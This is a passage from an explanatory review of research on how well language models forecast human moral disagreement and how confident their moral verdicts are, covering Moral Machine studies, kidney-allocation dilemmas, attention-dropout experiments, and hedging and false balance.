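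The usual method is to ask a model the same question many times and treat its answers as a sample of people's answers. Dillion and colleagues did this 500 times per question and compared the results with asking the model what share of people would choose each answer. In another version, the model estimated only the mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) of people's answers, and the researchers used these to draw a bell curve, cut off at the ends of the scale. A longer prompt also asked about lopsidedness and double peaks. For the family questions, Llama 3.3 also answered as each of 500 real participants per country, given their age, sex, religion and other details.

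One of their measures of error is the total variation distance,

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of people who gave answer $i$ and $q_i$ is the forecast share. It is the share of answers that would have to change for the two to match. If people split 60/40 and the forecast is 95/5, the distance is 0.35.

| Method | GPT-5, scenarios | Qwen3-32B, scenarios | GPT-4.1, family questions | Llama 3.3, family questions |
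|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Playing participants | – | – | – | 0.37 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Longer description | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Stated shares | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Average of stated shares and bell curve | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

(The family columns cover the 36 questions with fixed answer options, with all countries pooled.)

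GPT-4.1 shows most clearly that sampling can give a poor picture of a model's estimate of the split. When it answered 500 times as a randomly chosen participant, its answers were very far from the human ones, yet it stated the shares fairly accurately when asked. For the scenarios, the sampling prompt asked for the model's own rating, so the narrow range of answers there isn't a forecast of human answers. Asking for shares doesn't always work best. Qwen3-32B gave usable shares for only 81 of the 144 scenarios, and did better with the simpler question about mean and spread. Memorization is an unlikely explanation for the results, because half of the scenarios were new and the results held for those alone.

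*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found the same advantage outside ethics, using texts that people had labelled for hate speech, emotion or the helpfulness of a chatbot's reply. The shares that models stated were closer to the annotators' split than the shares from ten sampled answers in 92.5% of comparisons. Models trained with reinforcement learning on problems with a single right answer did better than ordinary assistants in 62% of comparisons on randomly chosen texts, but in only 18% on texts that closely divided the annotators.

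A distance of 0.27 is hard to judge without a baseline. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) provides one by giving a perfect forecast 100 points and a forecast that all answers are equally popular 0. It tested 45 models on 20 sets of human answers, only some of them about morality. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 41. Most scored under 20, and ten scored below 0. The leading models forecast attitudes in surveys better than choices in moral dilemmas, such as those of the Moral Machine.

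Across eight models, scores on SimBench correlated at 0.94 with scores on a hard test of general knowledge and reasoning. This fits the idea that factual ability helps models forecast opinion, although the knowledge test measures accuracy rather than calibration. Larger models also did better on SimBench, and all the models tested are from 2025 or earlier, so today's best models may well forecast more accurately.

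Hu and colleagues report that post-training improved models' forecasts by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agree, but worsened them where people were most divided. They think post-training teaches models to settle on one favoured answer. This is plausible, but the scoring may exaggerate the effect, because a model that forecasts an even split on every question will score well on the evenly split ones. Base models may have benefited from this. The researchers also read the base models' forecasts from token probabilities, whereas the assistants stated theirs in words.

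Predicting what people will do also differs from predicting what they think is right. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), models predicted whether people would report someone, a choice similar to the nurse's. Their predictions correlated strongly with human annotators' answers (rank correlations above 0.90) but were off by an average of 23 percentage points. Models seem better at ranking cases by how much support they attract than at estimating the level of support.

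GPT-5's estimates of how much people disagree, measured by the standard deviation of their ratings, correlated with the real figures at 0.53, compared with 0.35 for GPT-4o mini and 0.32 for GPT-3.5. GPT-5's estimates therefore account for a little over a quarter of the variation in disagreement between scenarios. GPT-5 was much better at predicting which scenarios would confuse people (0.81), though that test included some very odd ones, such as someone rescuing a tree from an injured kitten.

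### From forecast to confidence

Dillion and colleagues also asked the three GPT models to rate their confidence in their own moral ratings from 1 to 7. All three were less confident on scenarios where people disagreed more, with correlations of −0.22 for GPT-3.5, −0.32 for GPT-4o mini and −0.44 for GPT-5. The models may base their confidence on how much disagreement they predict, or they may just have kept their answers consistent, because the prompt asked how much people's ratings would vary immediately before it asked for confidence. It is unclear whether the models would be as cautious with users, who rarely bring up survey respondents before asking for advice.

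The models' confidence was a poor guide to their error, which the study defines as the distance between a model's rating and the average human rating. More confident ratings were slightly closer to the average for GPT-3.5 (a correlation of −0.21 between confidence and error) and slightly further from it for GPT-4o mini (0.20). There was no relationship for GPT-5 (−0.02). This is a little surprising, because on a wider set of scenarios the models made larger errors where people disagreed more. GPT-5 was, however, more confident on scenarios where the shares it forecast were more accurate.

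"Error" is a loaded word here, because a model with good reasons for an unusual moral view would count as wrong. The family questions avoid this problem because the models forecast the average human answer and rated their confidence in the forecast, which is ordinary factual confidence about a moral subject. Across 1,151 country-question pairs, GPT-4.1's confidence was nearly unrelated to its error (correlation −0.04). Across the 36 pooled questions, it tended to be more confident when it was further off (0.35). Llama 3.3 did better, with correlations of −0.22 and −0.39. However, GPT-4.1 tended to be more confident about the countries whose averages it predicted best.

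None of these figures measures calibration in the strict sense, because a rating of 6 out of 7 does not specify how often a forecast should be right. The ratings can only show whether a model is more confident in its better answers, and GPT-4.1 often was not.

Another test is whether a model's own verdicts divide where people's do. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, took 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva also used. Ten models judged each one acceptable or unacceptable, as many times as people had. The GPT models' share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the commenters' share by 25 percentage points on average. The gap was small where nearly all commenters agreed and about 34 points where they were evenly split.

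A model could get the same average without any information about how much people disagree. If it always gave the majority's verdict, its gap would be about 45 points on dilemmas that split people 55/45 and 5 points on those that split them 95/5. Over the study's five equally large consensus groups, that averages about 25 points. A model that answered half and half on every dilemma would also average about 25. The GPT models' answers did vary somewhat on the closest dilemmas, since a model that always gave the same verdict would have missed by about 50 points there. But they mostly gave one answer, usually "acceptable".

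The gap shows that the models' own verdicts only weakly reflect human disagreement. It doesn't show that the models misjudge that disagreement, because Russo and colleagues never asked them what other people would say. Telling a model to answer as a Reddit user of a given age and gender didn't narrow the gap. Giving it a different set of values each time cut the best average gap from 22 points to 8, but the researchers had drawn those values from commenters' explanations, so much of the variety came from people. When the models weren't given values, the ten they cited most made up 82% of all the values they cited, compared with 35% for the commenters' top ten.

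A model can match majority labels and still show this narrowness. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority's moral label 88% to 89% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. But the moral grounds the models gave were more alike than those people gave. Sauter and Schirmer also took disagreement into account, sorting the answers to each of 20 dilemmas as clearly for breaking the rule, clearly against it, or divided. GPT-4o mini's answers fell into the same category as the human respondents' on 13 dilemmas, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's did on 10.

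Models' answers reflect disagreement among people more visibly when the models can decline to take a side. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) included "Unknown/Hard to Say" as an answer option. Every model chose it more often when the three annotators split 2–1 than when they agreed, and most often when all three gave different answers. For most models, the most common mismatch was choosing this option when an annotator had taken a side.

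However, models can also be cautious when people mostly agree. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared models' advice with that of a Reddit relationship forum, including 153 posts where at least 70% of comments urged the writer to leave. The models' advice differed most from the forum's on the posts where commenters agreed most. The forum may be too quick to recommend breaking up, so the models weren't necessarily wrong. But a model that is equally cautious about everything isn't responding to how much people disagree.

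### What a headcount leaves out

Testing whether a forecast causes a change in confidence requires changing what the model or person believes about the split, because correlations can't show causation. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, did this with 2,159 people. Each person judged two dilemmas from Reddit, then judged them again after seeing how forum members had voted, how certain each side was, both, or neither.

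When participants didn't see the vote, 5.3% of their judgments weakened, meaning that they switched verdicts or became less confident. This rose to 15.9% when they saw the vote, and to 27.3% among those who learned that they were in the minority. Nearly three quarters of the judgments in that last group still didn't weaken, so a model that kept most of its confidence after learning that people disagreed with it would be behaving much as people do. This doesn't prove that the model would be right to do so, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that the revised judgments were better.

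The study also shows that a vote count leaves out how certain people are. The researchers used a language model to classify how certain commenters sounded in 54,827 comments on 135 dilemmas. When the minority was smaller than about 30%, the majority usually sounded more certain. Near an even split, either side could sound more certain. Two dilemmas can therefore both split people 55/45 even though people are hesitant about one and have no doubts about the other. A model that forecasts only the split doesn't capture this difference, and most of the surveys used to score the model don't measure it.

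When participants saw both the vote and the certainty, the certainty of people who agreed with them still made them less likely to weaken their views, but the certainty of people who disagreed no longer had a clear effect. People don't treat the two sides' confidence as equally good evidence, which is a reason to be careful about using their reactions as a model for machines.

Annotators can also disagree because some of them make mistakes. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, compared Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick with nearly 700 annotators on more than 100,000 texts. The models and annotators identified which moral values a text expresses, such as care or loyalty, but did not judge whether anything is right or wrong. The Bayesian method used in the study assumes that each text has one true label and estimates how reliably each annotator identifies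 it.

On average, annotators missed a value that was present 53% of the time and saw one that was absent 10% of the time. Suppose three such annotators label a text, and only one of them sees an appeal to loyalty. Starting from even odds, the probability that the appeal is really there is

$$\frac{0.47 \times 0.53^2}{0.47 \times 0.53^2 + 0.10 \times 0.90^2} \approx 0.62.$$

When only one annotator identifies a value, that annotator is probably right, because annotators miss values much more often than they imagine them. By this standard, the models typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators, mainly because they missed far fewer values (19%).

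That is a sensible way to treat disagreement about what a text expresses. But the models answered only true or false for each value, so the study doesn't test whether they knew which texts the annotators would disagree about. Applying the method to euthanasia would mean assuming that there is a true answer and that people tend to recognize it, which is much of what the two sides dispute.

### Whose disagreement

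The International Social Survey Programme has the best samples here, with at least 1,000 adults drawn at random in each country. GPT-4.1 forecast average answers most accurately for the United States and least accurately for Japan, where its mean squared error was more than three times as large. However, the questions used were only about family life. The 727 people who rated the scenarios were all Americans recruited through an online platform, matched to the population by age, gender and ethnicity but not by religion or politics.

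Religion and politics influence moral opinion a good deal, and models are bad at predicting how opinion varies with them. Hu and colleagues found that the leading models were worse at forecasting answers when asked about a specific group. Their performance dropped most for groups defined by how religious they are (10 points) and least for men and women (1 point). The researchers deliberately chose questions on which groups differ, so the typical drop is probably smaller.

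The Reddit figures come from people who enjoy judging strangers' conflicts in English. Commenters can read earlier verdicts before giving their own, and Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests that this affects some of them. Russo and colleagues kept only the 7% of rewritten posts that GPT-4o mini never recognized as coming from the forum, and Chen and colleagues deliberately picked many closely divided posts, so neither set shows how often everyday dilemmas divide people.

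Small groups of annotators add noise. If 80% of a population would give one answer, three randomly chosen people will still be unanimous 52% of the time. Many questions that count as settled in a three-person study would therefore divide the population, with a fifth of people disagreeing.

In their scenario prompts, Dillion and colleagues asked about "a sample of human participants" without saying where the participants lived. A model has to infer which population is meant, and that inference can affect its accuracy more than its forecasting skill does. For example, a forecast of views on capital punishment that fits American adults would be far off for philosophers.

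## Overconfidence on contested moral choices

Language models tend to answer hard moral dilemmas much more uniformly than people do. If 55% of people would have a self-driving car spare a pedestrian and 45% would have it spare the passenger, a model will often choose the same side nearly every time. By the agreement standard, the model is overconfident. But a model can give the same answer every time without being very sure of it, and each person in an evenly divided crowd may be certain. Most of the evidence on moral overconfidence compares one model with a crowd, which makes it easy to confuse how much the answers agree with how sure the model or each person is.

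### Stronger preferences than the public's

Much of this research builds on *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), which collected nearly 40 million choices from over two million people. Its brake-failure dilemmas, described earlier, vary nine factors, including whether people are crossing legally. The effect of a factor is the difference between the probabilities of sparing two groups. For age it was 0.49, meaning people were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than elderly ones. This is roughly a 75/25 split in dilemmas that set the young against the old. An effect of 1 would mean that people always spared the favored group.

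Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, put such dilemmas to four models and concluded that they might lean toward "more uncompromising decisions" than people. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the test to 52 models, including these two:

| Preference | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
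| Humans over pets | 0.6 | over 0.9 | 0.9 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.6 to 0.7 | over 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Law-abiding over law-breaking | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | over 0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Language models often amplify people's moral preferences, but not always. People favored pedestrians over passengers 55/45, while GPT-4 favored them 75/25. People favored humans over pets 80/20, while GPT-4 did so by at least 95/5. Yet a January 2024 version of GPT-4 was the closest of all 52 models to people overall. GPT-4o had a weaker preference for the young than people did (0.2 against 0.5), and several Claude models preferred passengers to pedestrians.

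These figures don't show that GPT-4 is more certain than a typical person, because strong and weak individual preferences can produce the same pooled effect. If 55% of people would always spare the pedestrian and 45% would always spare the passenger, the crowd's effect is 0.1, but each person's effect is 1 in one direction or the other, which is stronger than GPT-4's 0.5. The crowd's effect could also be 0.1 if every person were close to undecided, and GPT-4 would then be firmer than nearly all of them.

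A small effect doesn't show that a model is uncertain either, because the effects measure how much weight each factor has, which is only loosely related to confidence. For example, a model could decide by who is crossing legally and use age only to break ties. It would be certain in every dilemma, but its age effect would be small because age would rarely change its choice.

The human figures also depend on which answers people are offered. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked 2,352 Americans and Britons how self-driving cars should be programmed. When participants had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women. When they could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% chose equal treatment. In a follow-up, most people still wanted cars to ignore gender, fitness and status even when the equal-treatment option explicitly mentioned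 deciding whom to kill.

This makes GPT-4's preference for women (0.4) hard to score. It is stronger than the Moral Machine's figure of 0.1 but weaker than the effect of about 0.75 in Bigman and Gray's forced choice, where the split was 87.7% to 12.3%. Judged by their three-option question, a model should have hardly any preference. Unlike the Moral Machine, Bigman and Gray asked for a general policy and varied one feature at a time, but it isn't obvious which of these questions a model's answers ought to match.

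Models also give stronger answers than the public to moral questions that don't involve self-driving cars. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) found that most models strongly rejected harming some people for the greater good and strongly endorsed caring about everyone's welfare equally. This combination matched neither the views of lay people nor any particular moral theory, though larger models were closer to the public. Strong agreement can reflect how important an issue is as well as certainty about it, so these results are weaker evidence about confidence than they may seem.

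Larger models are also closer to people on the Moral Machine. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026), which covered 75 model configurations, a tenfold increase in size went with a 21% smaller distance from human preferences. Models that reason at length before answering were closer too, especially the small ones. The distance combines all nine effects into one number,

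$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{s=1}^{9} (h_s - m_s)^2},$$

where $h_s$ is the human effect of factor $s$ and $m_s$ the model's. It has the drawback of treating exaggeration and understatement alike. If people's effect is 0.6, a model at 0.9 and a model at 0.3 are equally far away. The result therefore doesn't show that larger models are less extreme, and Sauter and Schirmer's finding that newer models are more decisive on MoralChoice gives some reason to doubt it.

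### Confidence in individual dilemmas

In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025) measured confidence more directly. They gave 32 open models 1,000 dilemmas for each of the nine Moral Machine factors. To get a one-token choice, they began every answer with "Case" and compared the token probabilities of "1" and "2". These added up to 98% on average, so rescaling them to 100% discards little. Their confidence score is $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the preferred option. An even split scores 0, an 80/20 split 0.36 and a 95/5 split 0.81.

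The score varied much more between models than between factors. Most of Google's Gemma models were very confident whatever the dilemma was about, and Meta's Llama models were generally less so. In the human data, people strongly favour saving more lives but are split almost evenly on whether the car should swerve or stay on course. Most models were about equally confident on both questions.

Equal confidence across factors seems more worrying than high confidence as such. Someone can reject the agreement standard and still expect a model to have more confidence in the claim that five deaths are worse than one than in the claim that swerving is worse than driving on. A model with the same confidence in both isn't distinguishing easy cases from hard ones. However, the pattern may have a less moral explanation, because a model that strongly favours the label "Case 1" will look confident on every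 factor, whatever its moral views.

Kwon and colleagues also divided each model's uncertainty into two parts, which helps to separate these explanations. Let $p_x$ be the probability of "Case 1" in dilemma $x$, and $H$ the entropy. Then

$$\underbrace{H(\text{average of } p_x)}_{\text{total entropy}} = \underbrace{\text{average of } H(p_x)}_{\text{conditional entropy}} + \text{mutual information}.$$

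The arithmetic is the same as in Scherrer and colleagues' consistency measure, but the average is over different dilemmas instead of different wordings of one. Three imaginary models show what the parts mean:

| Model | Probability of "Case 1" | Total entropy | Conditional entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 50% in every dilemma | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Decides by content | 95% in half, 5% in the other half | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
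| Favours a label | 95% in every dilemma | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

Conditional entropy is the part that describes how sure a model is when it faces a particular dilemma. Total entropy is a poor measure of moral uncertainty. If each side of a dilemma is equally likely to come first, a model that decides by content will choose "Case 1" about half the time and have a total entropy near 1, however certain it is. A low total entropy then suggests a preference for a label. (It could also come from an unbalanced set of dilemmas, a problem that Oh and Demberg found in Takemoto's original scenarios.)

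### Does noise make models less overconfident?

Kwon and colleagues then tried to make the models less certain. Language models use *attention* to link each word to earlier words in the text, and *attention dropout* randomly switches off some of these links. Developers normally use dropout only in training, if at all, but they applied it while the models were answering. With 10% dropout, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to human preferences, seven moved further away and one did not change. The distance fell from 0.69 to 0.52 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and from 1.81 to 1.30 for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

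They attribute this to reduced overconfidence, but their entropy figures don't fit that explanation well. Total entropy and mutual information rose while conditional entropy hardly changed, so on average the models were about as sure of each answer as before.

Noise can produce this pattern. Suppose the model that favours a label gives "Case 1" 95% in every dilemma, but dropout randomly reverses this to 5% in one dilemma out of ten. Conditional entropy stays at 0.29, because the model is just as certain each time. The average probability of "Case 1" falls to 86%, so total entropy rises to 0.58 and mutual information rises from 0 to about 0.30. The answers then appear to depend more on the dilemma, although they vary only with which links dropout turned off. Averaging many noisy runs of each dilemma before calculating the entropies would remove this false increase.

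Randomly reversing some of its answers also brings an extreme model closer to people. If noise reverses a share $f$ of the answers, every effect shrinks to $(1-2f)$ times its size. Suppose two factors have effects of 0.6 and 0.1 on people's choices and 0.9 and 0.5 on a model's. The distance between the model and people is 0.50. Reversing 20% of the model's answers at random shrinks its effects to 0.54 and 0.30, and the distance falls to 0.21, even though the model is no better at telling which dilemmas are hard.

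Almost any added noise would have brought many of the 32 models closer to people's choices. If a chooser flipped a coin in every dilemma, all nine of its effects would be zero. Judging by the human effects that bin Ahmad and Takemoto report, its distance from people would be about 1.1 to 1.2. Eighteen of the models were further from people than that before any noise was added.

Some details also suggest that dropout mostly softened choices. Kwon and colleagues note that it could make models less like people on age and species. People have strong preferences about both, so weakening a model's preferences can easily go too far. In a blind check on Qwen3-1.7B, three annotators answered 100 of the dilemmas, and dropout reduced the model's mean squared error against their average choices from 0.369 to 0.263. Answering 50% every time would have done better, with an error of at most 0.25.

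Softening can't explain everything, because it shrinks a preference without reversing it. Qwen3-8B tended to save the smaller group without dropout and the larger group with dropout. A change in the label the model favours might explain this reversal, if the larger group appeared under one label more often than the other. An easy control would be to reverse some of each model's answers at random and see how much of the improvement this doesn't explain.

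### The same hard choice every time

In *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu asked models both what they would choose and how difficult the choice was. In April 2025 they gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.2 (90B) three kinds of trade-off from an earlier psychological study of people. A *taboo* trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as workers' safety against profit. A *routine* trade-off involves only ordinary values, such as higher pay against a shorter commute. In a *tragic* trade-off, both values are sacred. In one example, the head of a company must choose between making a factory safer for its workers and reducing its pollution, because the budget doesn't cover both.

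Each model went through the protocol 15 times, for 60 trials in all. It gave its choice on a slider, where lower numbers favour the first option, and then rated the difficulty.

| Trade-off | Difficulty | Average slider position | First option | Midpoint | Second option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 2.30 | 1.48 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Routine | 4.93 | 3.45 | 43% | 52% | 5% |
| Tragic | 4.69 | 2.65 | 87% | 10% | 3% |

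Models rated the tragic trade-offs as about twice as difficult as the taboo ones, but chose the first option in 87% of trials. Hubbard and colleagues call this shedding crocodile tears, because the models seem to agonize over a decision and then almost always favour the same values. The researchers worry that users will trust a model more because it appears to struggle.

The comparison with people is indirect, because Hubbard and colleagues tested only models and took the human pattern from the earlier research. They report that people choose between tragic options more or less at random. But a group may split evenly when each person in it would make the same choice again. Sixty trials of four models are closer to asking four people fifteen times each than to asking sixty people once each, and it would not be surprising if four people mostly repeated their answers.

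The order of the options may also have mattered. The more popular option was listed first in both versions of the tragic trade-off (workers' safety in one, flood prevention in the other). Hubbard and colleagues plausibly suggest that the models prioritise immediate threats to human safety. But in the routine trade-offs, where safety wasn't at stake, the models also chose the first option in 26 of the 29 answers where they took a side. Those options may have been better, or the models may favour whichever option comes first. Repeating the trials with the order swapped would help distinguish these explanations.

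Most importantly, the slider answers show that models can choose the same option consistently without strongly preferring it. The figures fit a scale from 1 to 7, where the midpoint is 4. The average answer was 84% of the way from the midpoint to the first option on taboo trade-offs, but only 45% of the way on tragic ones. The models mostly leaned the same way on the tragic trade-offs, but much less firmly. Counting only the choices gives 87% for tragic trade-offs and 100% for taboo ones, which hides most of this difference.

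A moderate slider position is also consistent with a high difficulty rating. A choice can be painful because something important is lost either way, even if one option is somewhat better. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients may find the decision terrible and still make it the same way each time.

People find tragic trade-offs harder than routine ones, but the models overall rated the two about equally difficult. Claude 3.7 Sonnet even rated the routine ones as harder (5.61 against 4.60), while putting its slider at the midpoint on average. Its ratings may reflect the lack of a clear favourite more than the seriousness of the stakes. GPT-4o, however, followed the human pattern in 13 of its 15 trials.

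### Kidneys and coin flips

A better test of confidence lets a person or a model decline to choose. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on simplified medical dilemmas in which two patients need the same kidney but differ in age, drinking habits or number of dependent family members. Nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, each answered 14 such questions 60 times at a temperature of 1.

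When people and models had to pick a patient, 17.3% of people's answers went against the human majority, while between 0.2% and 6.2% of a model's answers went against that model's own majority. This again compares one model with a crowd. Dickerson and colleagues reply that they aren't treating the model as a population. They think its answers should be compared with the full range of human ones because a hospital might consult a single system repeatedly.

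The reply makes sense if the worry is that one system would replace many different judgments, but it doesn't show that the system is too sure of its answer. Variation among human decision-makers also has drawbacks as well as benefits, since it can mean that two similar patients get different treatment depending on who is on duty.

A second version largely avoids this objection by letting both people and models flip a coin instead of picking a patient. A person who chooses the coin flip is personally undecided, whatever other people think. People chose it at broadly similar rates across all the scenarios, while models chose it in very few. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models but substantially less than people.

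The models' reluctance seems to extend beyond coin flips. Dickerson and colleagues replaced the coin flip with other ways of not choosing: both patients deserve the kidney, neither does, they are too similar, or more information is needed. Models rarely chose any of these, although the wording made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Seeing their earlier answers might also have encouraged the models to keep picking patients. Asking each question separately made three models slightly more willing to flip a coin. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro then always flipped a coin in two of the scenarios where the patients differed only in how much they drank.

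This is the best evidence here that models express less doubt than individual people do. It isn't conclusive, because choosing a coin flip can also express a firm moral view. Someone may be certain that both patients have an equal claim and that only a lottery is fair, much as Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to ignore gender. A model that rarely chooses the coin flip might therefore reflect a different moral view rather than too little doubt. But a model that also hardly ever asks for more information, when given only three facts about each patient, is probably too ready to decide.

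Other results suggest that models settle these dilemmas by fairly simple rules. When two patients differed in age, drinking and general health, both DeepSeek models always chose the younger one. Most people also favoured the young, but could make an exception for an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. In another set of scenarios, models matched people on the clear cases, where over 90% of people usually agreed. On several of the controversial cases, most models consistently chose the patient most people rejected. A rule that ranks one consideration above all others gives a confident answer in every case it covers, even when people find the considerations closely balanced.

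### Is a firm answer a mistake?

There is a good case that choosing the same option every time isn't overconfidence. As with the factual guesses described earlier, a model that must choose does best by always picking the option it rates more likely to be right, even if the margin is small. A perfectly calibrated model that chose this way would therefore look deterministic in most of these experiments.

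Consistency is also valuable in its own right. If a hospital gave kidneys to younger patients 75% of the time because 75% of the public favours them, it would treat patients unequally for no reason they could accept. Majorities can also be wrong, and Kwon and colleagues themselves ask whether machines should reproduce human judgments or try to improve on them.

Those who take the opposing view point out that users usually see one answer and not the distribution behind it. Dickerson and colleagues argue that a model that always recommends the same patient hides reasonable disagreement and makes its recommendation harder to contest. Moral overconfidence matters more in a model than in a friend, who influences only a few people, because a popular model could give the same verdict to millions. Peer disagreement is also a reason not to be nearly certain about who should get the kidney, even for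 a model that happens to be right.

The two views are largely compatible. The first defends choosing the same option every time, and the second objects to presenting the choice as settled. A model can recommend the younger patient in every run while saying that the case is close and that many people would decide otherwise. Overconfidence would then have to be judged by what the model says about its choice, or by whether it abstains when given the option. By this standard, the models in Hubbard and colleagues' study may have done fairly well, since they took a side but gave moderate slider positions and high difficulty ratings. The models that almost never used the coin flip or its alternatives did worse.

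A firm choice is also harder to defend when an irrelevant change can reverse it. Claude 3.5 Haiku switched its preferred kidney patient in five of the 14 scenarios when the second patient was described first. In all five, the patients had different numbers of dependents. The model's choices in these scenarios had mostly been consistent before the change, so their consistency was not a sign of a well-founded view.

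Instructions can move models even further. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) had models rate government actions that restrict a right, such as limits on free movement during an emergency, from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). Gemma 3 (27B) averaged 2.27 by default but close to 5 when told to act as a staunch defender of government authority. Under the same instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4. A model that follows such an instruction may only be playing a role, so the shift doesn't prove that its default view was weakly held. Still, a user who sees only one firm verdict can't tell whether the model would reverse it under a different instruction.

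Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the most stable models in the kidney study. Its preferred patient stayed the same in all 14 scenarios when Dickerson and colleagues swapped the patients, shuffled the questions or removed its earlier answers. Its choices are therefore more likely than Claude 3.5 Haiku's to reflect settled preferences, but those preferences could still be mistaken.

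## False balance, hedging and declining to answer

A chatbot that recommends the same kidney patient every time may be too firm, but a chatbot can also be too reluctant to commit itself. Researchers often count any answer that avoids taking a side as "neutral", which lumps together at least four different kinds of answer. Suppose a user asks whether it is wrong to eat meat:

| Behaviour | Example answer | What it expresses |
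|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | "I lean slightly towards thinking it's wrong, but I could easily be mistaken." | How sure the model is |
| Report of disagreement | "Philosophers are almost evenly divided on this." | What other people think |
| Reticence | "I'd rather not give my own view, but I can go through the arguments." | A policy about sharing views |
| Claim of equality | "Eating meat and avoiding it are equally good choices." | A moral verdict |

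Only the first answer expresses low moral confidence. The second is a factual claim, and the survey of philosophers described earlier supports it (48% on one side, 45% on the other). A model could say it truthfully while being 99% sure that eating meat is wrong. A model that declines to answer could also have any level of confidence.

The fourth answer takes a side, though it may sound the most neutral. Many meat-eaters would agree that eating meat and avoiding it are both fine, but people who think eating meat is wrong would not. Answering a question about abortion with "It's a personal choice" has the same problem.

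Even when both options are acceptable, calling them equal is a substantive claim. Venugopal (2026), in *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models*, gives the example of a scholarship with two candidates, one with better grades and one in greater financial need. To simplify his example, give student A a score of 1 for merit and 0 for need, and student B the reverse. If merit has weight $\alpha$ and need has weight $1-\alpha$, the totals are

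$$V(A) = \alpha, \qquad V(B) = 1-\alpha,$$

which are equal only when $\alpha$ is exactly 0.5. So "both are equally deserving" assumes a particular weighting, while "it depends on how much need should count" doesn't.

Venugopal concludes that some hedging is correct because the question doesn't contain enough information to settle the answer. This reasoning works for the scholarship case, but it would also justify hedging on moral questions with clear answers. He counts an answer as strictly correct only if it follows from the available premises, and a user who asks whether to kick a dog for fun hasn't supplied the premise that cruelty is wrong. A model needs some moral premises of its own, and people disagree about which ones it should have.

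*False balance* means presenting a question as more evenly contested than the reference standard supports. For example, most American adults call capital punishment justified, while most philosophers call it impermissible. A model that called opinion evenly divided would be falsely balanced by either standard, because it would understate the public's support and the philosophers' opposition.

### Whether the question allows a neutral answer

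Two studies took questions from the same website, ProCon, and found nearly opposite behaviour in language models. ProCon belongs to Encyclopaedia Britannica and collects arguments for and against positions on issues such as gun control.

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) built the No-Consensus Benchmark from ten sets of questions on which they expected people to disagree. Half of its "controversial questions" come from ProCon. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, could side with a position, reject it or call the matter debatable. The published figures imply that every model gave a neutral answer to at least 79% of the controversial questions. On moral dilemmas, the lower bound varied by model, from 34% for the larger Llama model to 69% for Mistral 7B.

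Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, instead told models to choose between two positions on each of 107 ProCon issues. They asked each question 90 times, using six neutral wordings. Five models answered on all 107 issues, and four more answered on the ten that most divided the first five. In 39% of all combinations of model and issue, at least 95% of the answers supported the same side. The five models nearly agreed on 26 issues, and on 21 of those almost all their answers took one side. These included school book bans, employer vaccine mandates and whether golf is a sport.

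Both studies tested Claude 3.5 Haiku. It gave neutral answers to at least 84% of the controversial questions when it could call them debatable, but it rarely declined to choose when Triedman and Shmatikov offered only two positions. The ProCon questions in the two studies weren't identical, but the answer format is a much more likely reason for the gap than the content of the questions. Radharapu and colleagues also left out the neutral option in an early trial, and GPT-4o often took a side.

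Other studies suggest that the wording of the neutral option matters too. *Mind the Gap* (January 2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked about their preferences, and counted both answers as neutral. Together they made up between 48% and 100% of replies, depending on the model. But "depends" can express uncertainty or a conditional view, while "equal preference" is closer to a claim that the options are equal.

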